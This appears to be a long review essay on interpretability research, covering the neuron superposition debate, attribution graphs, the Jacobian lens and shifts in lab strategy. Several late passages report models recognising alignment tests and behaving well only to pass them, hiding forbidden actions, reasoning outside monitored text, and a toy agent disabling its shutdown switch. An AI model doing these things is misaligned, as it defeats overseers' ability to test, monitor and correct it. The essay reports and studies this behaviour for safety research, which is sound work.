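Sparse autoencoders became popular because most researchers believed that single neurons mix unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the car circuit that first suggested superposition, proposed as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata's employer, the startup Goodfire, has a commercial interest in the hypothesis. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

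### The car circuit reconsidered

When Cammarata and Olah found the car circuit in InceptionV1 in 2019, they thought that the network stored the car signal in a combination of dog neurons and that later neurons could recover it.

To recover the signal, a later neuron would need weights suited to the whole combination. Suppose a car activates dog neurons P, Q and R at 1 each, while a dog activates only one of them at a time. A later neuron that computes max(0, P + Q + R − 2) outputs 1 for the car and 0 for the dog.

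Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination, and concludes that the circuit was ordinary generalization and composition. It was the only such circuit in *Zoom In*, and Cammarata never saw another and knows of no other published example.

Superposition is useful only if a later part of the network can undo the mixture. The lack of such a part is therefore strong evidence against the original interpretation, but weaker evidence about circuits that nobody has checked in this way.

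Cammarata also now thinks that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Olah and colleagues had rejected an explanation of this kind in 2020 after looking at the neuron's feature visualizations. But people can easily miss what a neuron's inputs have in common. A comment on *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a direction that tracks entropy. The direction would look like a jumble to a researcher who knows little thermodynamics, even though it has one precise meaning.

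### InceptionV1 with a newer architecture

Researchers found almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret, which had been a better reason for pessimism than any single neuron. Cammarata blames the architecture for making the later layers "overflow" and weak tools for making them look even worse.

To test this, Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. By Cammarata's count, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the new network's last layer are easy to interpret.

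Cammarata also tested superposition more directly by training versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks store unrelated features together when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have the most confusing neurons. Cammarata found that their neurons were coarser instead. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds.

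These results show that a network of this size can classify photographs without a confusing last layer. They leave open what the confusing neurons in the original were doing, so Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed its least interpretable neurons during training.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most neurons that still seem to mix unrelated things to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from its existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs, although each step was small. The idea first appeared in a subsection of the 2021 paper on CLIP's multimodal neurons.

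Under superposition, two features can share a neuron simply because they rarely interfere, so knowing one reveals almost nothing about the other. Recursive generalization instead predicts that each new response should be related to one the neuron already had. In the retrained original, Cammarata found that even the neurons that were hardest to interpret had begun responding to related features.

This account might also explain why feature visualizations of the cat-and-car neuron show both cat faces and car fronts. The neuron could have begun by detecting a V shape and later developed a separate response to each.

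A determined person can find a link between almost any two things, which weakens the explanation. Watching a neuron during training helps because it shows which response came first. In a stricter test, people would judge how closely the two responses in each pair are related, without knowing which pairs are real and which are random.

### Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B

Cammarata makes similar claims about language models, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audits count neuron poles instead of neurons. In many recent language models, a neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and computes

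a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the residual stream and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The neuron adds a × w to the stream, where a is its activation and w is its fixed output vector. If g · x is 3, SiLU(g · x) is about 2.9. If u · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and if u · x is −2, it is about −5.7. The neuron can therefore push the stream strongly in either of two opposite directions, and each sign of its activation is a pole.

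| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

Counting poles makes the figures look better than counting neurons would, because a neuron that detects one thing with positive activations and something unrelated with negative ones counts as two clean poles.

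The figures also depend on the cutoff below which the researcher ignores activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Suppose such a neuron is active on 1,000 words. Its ten strongest activations, from 5 to 10, come from passages about the *Titanic*, and the rest, all below 5, come from other passages. A researcher who counts only activations of at least half the maximum will find only passages about the *Titanic*, while one who counts the strongest 10% will find that 90 of the 100 words come from other passages.

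Cammarata had encountered this problem in 2020 with the weak activations of a curve detector. According to the new essay, its percentages are rough and were included because early reviewers wanted a number. Considering only strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons in smaller, more closely examined samples were not arbitrary mixtures.

Earlier studies had reached different results. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to newer models and better tools. One earlier tool had listed several unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text, although the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next.

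### Goodfire's follow-up study

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, gave more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model divides the neurons in each MLP layer into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token.

They first tested whether the model needs its weak activations. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, this increase would typically lower the probability of the correct token by about 6% of its previous value. This suggests that ignoring weak activations is often reasonable, although the increase in loss is not negligible.

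Tigges and colleagues then examined how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier parts of the model activated it and which later parts used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron detects Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

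The analysis also includes baselines made from random directions, which combine many neurons. These baselines are important because a procedure for grouping and describing activations may find tidy groups in almost anything, as sparse autoencoders can in random networks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this danger to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

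AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways.

- **Detection:** A language model used the description to judge whether a neuron would activate on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. The predictions undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such predictions could undo.
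- **Writing new text:** Agents used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy, since someone told that a neuron detects Colorado can quickly rule out most random passages. Passages about Utah would be harder to rule out. The writing test is more impressive, because a description that merely fitted old examples would be a poor guide to writing new ones that activate the neuron more strongly. The writing test is also roughly a text version of feature visualization.

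### Shone and Dunlap's study of outputs

Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, published a separate study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked mainly at what neurons add to the residual stream, and less at what activates them. They read the output vectors with a tool called the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

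One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John", which connects two topics that otherwise seem unrelated. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap addressed three reasons why researchers had moved away from neurons.

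1. Neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
2. The way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.
3. Models spread facts over many neurons. They confirmed that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

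The first finding bears most directly on superposition. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so if that vector combined "car" and "dog", the neuron would add some of both whenever it was active. Shone and Dunlap rarely saw this. However, they counted only concepts they could recognize in a neuron's output, so they could have missed any that the J-lens did not detect.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also found that selected neurons, which need no extra training, steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

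### Replies

Some researchers were very enthusiastic about Cammarata's essay, and one called it a major moment in scientific history. But according to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

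Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Researchers can know the main job of most neurons and still understand very little about how those neurons work together to produce an answer.

The most detailed technical reply concerns sparsity. Goodfire's figure came from one model and left out that model's shared expert, a group of neurons that is active for every token. inneratom-ai calculated that including the shared expert raises the share of neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from about 8% to about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% must be kept to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

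inneratom-ai also tested 17 dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, and six mixture-of-experts models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear meaning, no person could read through them all to explain one prediction.

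The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only the tokens the router selects for it. inneratom-ai found evidence of this effect in two models but had not yet checked Goodfire's model, where it may not apply. inneratom-ai also plans to test the 90% estimate.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire had used. Safety researchers want explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations, so the post proposed testing gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt. A description that works on ordinary text could fail on any of these.

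### Where superposition might occur

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one.

Networks can use superposition. The toy networks that Anthropic (2022) trained did so, and the new studies of neurons don't challenge that result.

The new evidence matters most for whether MLP neurons use superposition, and it mostly suggests that they use little or none. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, supports this view on theoretical grounds, arguing that superposition everywhere would create too much interference and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gain. Linsefors also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons.

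Some evidence against reading neurons one at a time doesn't support superposition. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that AlexNet, an older vision network, was easier to explain with principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Principal components are at right angles and can't outnumber the neurons, so this result shows that combinations of neurons matter, but not that the network stores more features than it has neurons. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) found that language models represent the days of the week with a shared core set of neurons and some others that differ between days. A researcher could understand each of those neurons separately and still miss how the model represents a particular day, such as Tuesday.

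The residual stream very probably uses superposition. Suppose a model's stream has 1,000 dimensions and its 50 MLP layers have 4,000 neurons each. All 200,000 neurons write to the same 1,000 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. Many neurons may write the same concept, which would reduce the number of separate features. But if most neurons have a clear function of their own, as Cammarata argues, superposition in the stream is more likely, because the stream probably has to carry far more features than it has dimensions.

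Even if every neuron were easy to understand, circuits researchers would still have to work out which connections between neurons matter. In a transformer, the direct connection between a neuron that writes vector w and a later neuron that reads with weights u has strength u · w. Two random vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size, so nearly every pair of neurons has some connection by accident. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. Such a connection can be large even between parts that are never active together.

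### Whether the field left neurons by mistake

Studying neurons one at a time was the part of circuits research closest to neuroscience. If Cammarata is right, the two best-known vision examples were poor reasons to stop studying neurons individually, and one of them, the car circuit, had a large influence for a single unreplicated case.

Researchers also had other reasons to turn from neurons to directions. Anthropic's team had little success with the MLP neurons of language models in 2021, and the low scores of 2023 also came from language models. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so anyone studying it needed directions. Better tools might have kept more people working on neurons, but neurons did look hopeless with the tools available then.

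The field still drew on neuroscience after this change, because sparse autoencoders owe much to Olshausen and Field's work on sparse coding.

The return to neurons in 2026 relies less on neuroscientists' methods than the work on curve detectors did. Hubel and Wiesel described a cell by the stimuli that excited it, and the "John" neuron looks incoherent when described that way. Its function became clear from its output vector, which researchers can read exactly in an artificial network.

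It is still uncertain whether the low scores came more from the old tools or the old models. Researchers could find out by applying the new tools to the 512 neurons of the transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. If those neurons now looked interpretable, researchers would have abandoned neurons largely because of their tools. If they still scored near zero, the earlier judgment would have been right about that model, and the mistake would have been to assume it also applied to larger ones.

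## 2025 and 2026: tracing computations in large language models, and a change of aims

Knowing what each neuron responds to would not explain how a language model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how a large model produces an individual answer, and several other laboratories adopted it. Yet by the end of 2026 the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both stopped treating complete reverse engineering as their main aim.

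### A substitute for the MLP layers

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues first trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for a model's MLP layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few active features at a time from a large dictionary. But while an autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, and so imitates the layer's computation.

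At layer ℓ, the transcoder computes its features' activations from the residual stream x(ℓ):

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

E(ℓ) is a matrix of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each feature can then contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and of every later one:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Training brings ŷ(ℓ) close to the real layer's output and penalizes active features. Letting a feature write to many layers makes the circuits shorter. If ten successive layers each strengthen the same concept a little, one feature can replace the whole chain.

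The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and the largest for an 18-layer research model had 10 million. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the research model's MLP layers with its 10-million-feature transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test was fairly demanding because they had left out tokens that the model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence.

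To deal with this, they corrected the substitute separately for each prompt. They added back whatever the transcoder had missed, as fixed error terms, and froze the attention weights and the rescaling in layer normalization at their values on that prompt. The corrected version matches the original model's output exactly, but even a very poor transcoder would match once its errors were added back. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected version to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and may differ from it elsewhere.

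### Attribution graphs

With so much frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts, and an attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the active features at each token, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate outputs. An edge from node s to node t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every direct path from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

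Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and a "say a capital" feature has activation 2 and a weight of 0.4 to the same target. The two edges have strengths 1.5 and 0.8, for a total input of 2.3. If the target's threshold is 1, this input activates it. If an experimenter suppresses "Texas", the input falls to 0.8, so the graph predicts that the target will be at zero.

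About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. It typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain, so the researcher groups similar features by hand and draws a diagram with perhaps half a dozen boxes. The published diagrams therefore depend partly on the researcher's judgment about which features belong together.

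Because the method freezes attention, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended where it did. One prompt gave the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, and the model supplied "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, probably because it mainly affected the attention weights. For an induction head, the method would miss the matching step, which is the interesting half of the algorithm. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an account of attention weights.

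A graph also covers only one prompt, whereas the weights between two curve detectors in InceptionV1 apply to every image. Ameisen and colleagues tried to interpret the transcoder's weights without reference to a prompt. They succeeded for the addition of small numbers, but interference between features generally made the weights harder to interpret than the graphs.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

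In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey, Joshua Batson and others applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have first identified the state as Texas and then produced the capital of Texas, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

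In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of a capital. The Texas features and the capital-name features together activated features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the team tested the graph by intervening in the original model. They inhibited a group of features by setting its activation to a negative multiple of the usual value.

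| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

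They took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This swap is the most convincing of the four tests, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect Sacramento. Some swaps with places other than U.S. states also worked but needed a stronger intervention.

The team labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so it could not fit the labels to the results. But some of the agreement was guaranteed, because the technique holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, and direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. Batson and coauthors therefore relied mostly on changes in the model's output. Setting features to negative values is also a stronger intervention than removing them, so, like strong artificial stimulation, it may act through paths the network does not normally use.

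The researchers reported that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases, including one on how the model plans rhymes, come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The researchers judged for themselves which results were satisfying, and they chose the prompts, many of which were short and simple, so the figure doesn't measure the success rate for ordinary conversations, which could well be lower.

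### What "biology" means here

Batson and coauthors compare training to evolution because both are fairly simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms. They also compare their tools to a microscope, features to cells, and the graphs to a wiring diagram of the brain, though they warn against taking the comparison with cells too literally.

No step of the algorithm came from these comparisons. Transcoders came from machine learning, and freezing the attention weights came from the 2021 work on small transformers. The idea of a sparse dictionary goes back partly to Olshausen and Field, but by 2025 interpretability researchers had been using it for years.

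The most specific borrowing is the term "coherent feedforward loop", from Uri Alon's classification of motifs. The team applied it to a pattern it had already found, in which Dallas influences Austin both directly and through Texas. In gene networks such a loop can filter out brief signals, but a single pass through a transformer has no obvious equivalent of a brief signal, so using the term does not imply that the biological explanation also applies.

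Biology had more influence on what the team counted as a finding. Batson and coauthors relied on case studies and argued that scientists judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible. They expected descriptive work to come before good theory, as it often has in biology. The comparison with compiled programs would imply a stricter standard, since a decompiler that worked on only a quarter of programs would not be much use.

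"Biology" here is therefore mostly an attitude, but it has practical consequences, and other laboratories shared it. In 2025 Anthropic released a library for making attribution graphs of open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), and researchers from five organizations replicated and extended the work. In an accompanying discussion on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argued that studying a model's mechanisms is closer to natural science than to engineering, because nobody programs them intentionally.

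### The Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs take a long time to read. It is quicker to translate the residual stream in the middle of a model into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Shone and Dunlap later used the J-lens on single neurons.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each showing how fast one number in an output vector changes as one number in an input vector increases. The lens for a given layer takes three steps.

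1. Choose a prompt and a token position, and calculate how a slight change to the residual stream there would change the stream at the final layer, both at that position and at later ones.
2. Repeat this over many positions in 1,000 prompts, and average the tables.
3. Multiply an activation by the average table, then apply the model's usual last step, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary.

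In symbols:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and W_U is the matrix that produces the logits. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

Averaging matters because a direction can promote a word for reasons specific to one text. Suppose one direction raises the score of "rugby" by 0.5 in almost every context, while another raises it by 4 in one text and lowers it by 4 in the next. The averages are 0.5 and 0, so the lens associates only the first direction with rugby.

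An older method, the logit lens, omits the Jacobian and treats the middle layers as if they used the same coordinates as the final layer. It works well in late layers and less well in earlier ones. The new lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the model and only the next token in the last few layers. It also has directions only for concepts that fit in a single token. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, later found that some positions contribute very noisy slopes to the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

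### What the experiments showed

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens gave "Soccer". When they swapped the directions for soccer and rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

This is not very surprising, since they had built the lens from effects on output. They then split the vector for a whole concept into two parts, one made from a few lens directions and one containing everything else. The first part typically held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They scaled all the changes to the same size and measured how often a swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers.

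| What they swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| Lens directions alone | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector made from lens directions | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% |

The 5% fell to zero when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers. So most of what the model represents about a concept seems to have little effect on whether it can name the concept. But the contrast comes partly from the method, because the "rest" is what remains after removing the directions that most affect the relevant words.

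Other results follow less easily from how the lens works. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and in the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens gave "orange". When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, the lens gave "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". None of this appeared in the copied sentence. Like people who try not to think of a white bear, the model had trouble ignoring a concept when told to. The concept appeared in the lens less often than when the model was told to concentrate on it, but more often than when it was given no instruction.

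The lens directions also seem to matter for some kinds of processing and not others. The model used the past tense when asked to continue a passage set in the past, although "past" never appeared in the lens. When the question was about the timing of the events, the word did appear while the model was reading the same passage. *J-Space* describes a related experiment in which intervening on the concept "Spanish" disrupted explicit reports and flexible reasoning about the language but left automatic language processing intact.

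Gurnee and colleagues then used the idea to change a model's behavior by training it to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior also improved in conversations without an interruption, and removing the newly implanted concepts largely reversed the improvement. Anthropic published a commentary by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache alongside one in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the paper's findings on an open model.

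### Whether the theory guided the work

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as a collection of specialized processors that mostly work separately. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can use. The workspace holds only a little information at a time, and people can report that information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

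Gurnee and colleagues state that they searched only for representations the model could put into words. They found, "rather surprisingly", that the same representations had the other properties of a workspace. The lens could have been developed without the theory, since it refines the logit lens using ordinary calculus. But the theory and related research on conscious access provided the list of properties to test. Without them, few interpretability researchers would have run a test such as asking a model to think about fruit while copying a sentence about a painting.

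The team borrowed this concept and went looking for examples of it, as the railway engineers did with superspreaders. Their reason for starting with words is less clear. It may have come from research on consciousness, where verbal report has often been the main sign that someone is aware of something. But interpretability researchers already had lenses that produced words, so the team might have started there anyway.

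Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, also exchanged several rounds of comments directly with Lindsey in May and June 2026. They report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the paper was still changing at the time, partly in response to their queries. Along with Brian Wandell's criticism in 2019, this is one of the best-documented cases of neuroscientists affecting circuits research.

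Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark because it offers a mechanistic, testable version of their hypothesis, but they are not neutral judges of evidence for their own theory. Gurnee and colleagues claim less, noting that a transformer has no clearly separate input processors and no feedback loops within a single pass. They also say they don't know whether concepts enter its workspace in the sudden way the theory describes, and they take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

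### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

While Anthropic was building on sparse dictionaries, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was losing confidence in them. In March 2025 the team reported testing them on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. Detectors that used a sparse autoencoder's features did worse than the simplest detector, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap.

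A probe has an advantage here because it is trained on labeled examples of what it should detect. Sparse autoencoders could still help researchers find things nobody thought to label. But the result was discouraging for a method meant to recover the model's own concepts, and the team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders.

Nanda explained the decision in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, trying to improve the autoencoders' scores for reconstructing a model in an interpretable way. Nanda doubted that he had learned much in the first half of that year, because better scores did not show whether the technique was useful.

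By December 2025 this had become a general strategy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Lewis Smith and six coauthors announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to what they called pragmatic interpretability. The team would choose safety problems suited to its skills and measure progress by experiment.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes one of its main examples from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Lindsey's team subtracted a vector associated with recognizing a test from the model's activations. This partly removed the effect of test recognition, and the measured rate of misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8%.

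One can make such a vector by taking the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one that looks like a test and one that doesn't. This requires no dictionary of features and no circuit. The 8% was enough to show that the 0% was misleading, but it is not a reliable estimate of how the model behaves in ordinary use, since the correction was partial and the intervention may have had other effects.

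### The record in safety work

Anthropic's researchers have since applied more elaborate tools to the same problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model recognized that it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the activation and does not directly reward true ones, so the team confirmed its findings with other methods.

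The Jacobian lens has served a similar purpose. In some alignment tests, it produced words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output contained no such reasoning. In others, it produced "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing those concepts sometimes led the model to behave maliciously when it otherwise had not.

These tools have mostly helped to find or explain particular problems, and using them to show that a model has no serious problem is much harder. Batson and coauthors wrote in 2025 that their method was quite likely to miss computations that mattered for safety, so finding nothing suspicious would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe. The later tools may miss fewer problems, but a lens that works best on single-token concepts in the middle layers can't rule out many of them either.

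### Anthropic's priorities and Amodei's goals

Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3. The team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward research on model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

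Lindsey gave several reasons. Researchers can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both developments make tools that inspect activations more urgent. In addition, AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and someone had to investigate why.

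The change did not mean giving up the older tools. In the June *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) had still called sparse autoencoders valuable.

In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's goal that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In the longer term, he hoped for something like a brain scan for AI that would very likely find faults such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. He expected this to take perhaps five to ten years but worried that very powerful AI would arrive first.

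Amodei's target was detection, which doesn't necessarily require a full decomposition, so Lindsey's post is compatible with it. The new priorities may even be a more direct route. The hard part is detecting problems "reliably". By December 2026 researchers had caught several real problems, but they had not shown what share of problems their tools would catch. They can estimate that share by planting known faults in models, but only for the kinds of fault they think to plant.

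### The case for full reverse engineering

Cammarata draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the disappointments with sparse autoencoders. If neurons are mostly clean after all, those failures are weak evidence about whether studying a network directly can work. Researchers could return to studying neurons and their connections, and use large numbers of AI agents to test explanations. This would address the old objection that this work takes too much human labor, but it would not by itself produce an explanation of a whole model that a person could follow.

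Another argument is that testing can't replace knowledge of a model's mechanisms, however good the tests are. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million uses. A million tests would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing, but a billion uses would lead to about 100 catastrophes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate such rare failures without having to observe one.

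The plan is to detect structure as training adds it to a model, and to use it to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behavior. Researchers would apply the estimate to a description of the inputs the model will receive, calculate the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce that probability. This is at least as ambitious as the original circuits program, but it doesn't require people to understand or name the structure the estimator uses, as long as its predictions are accurate.

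## 2014 to 2026: theories of agency and goals alongside the circuits work

While Olah and others were learning to visualize neurons, a small group of researchers was working on what goals and choices are in general. Much of this work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The problems on Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda included how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out, and why it would let people correct it.

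The problem of correction illustrates the style of this work. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if its operators switch it off, which has a 30% chance of happening. It can expect 7 points if it leaves the switch alone, but 9 if it spends 1 point disabling the switch. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and two coauthors examined a remedy that compensates the agent for a shutdown. With 10 points of compensation, leaving the switch alone is worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent no longer interferes. But it also has no reason to keep the switch working, and wouldn't spend even a tenth of a point to repair it.

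This argument applies to anything that maximizes expected points, but it doesn't involve neural networks and gives no way to tell whether a particular network does so. MIRI's researchers later studied reasoning under mathematical uncertainty and agents that are part of the world they reason about. In 2024 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication, and its agent-foundations team left.

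### Optimizers inside trained networks

In June 2019, with MIRI's support, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the theoretical work that came closest to circuits. They asked what would happen if training produced a network that was itself an optimizer.

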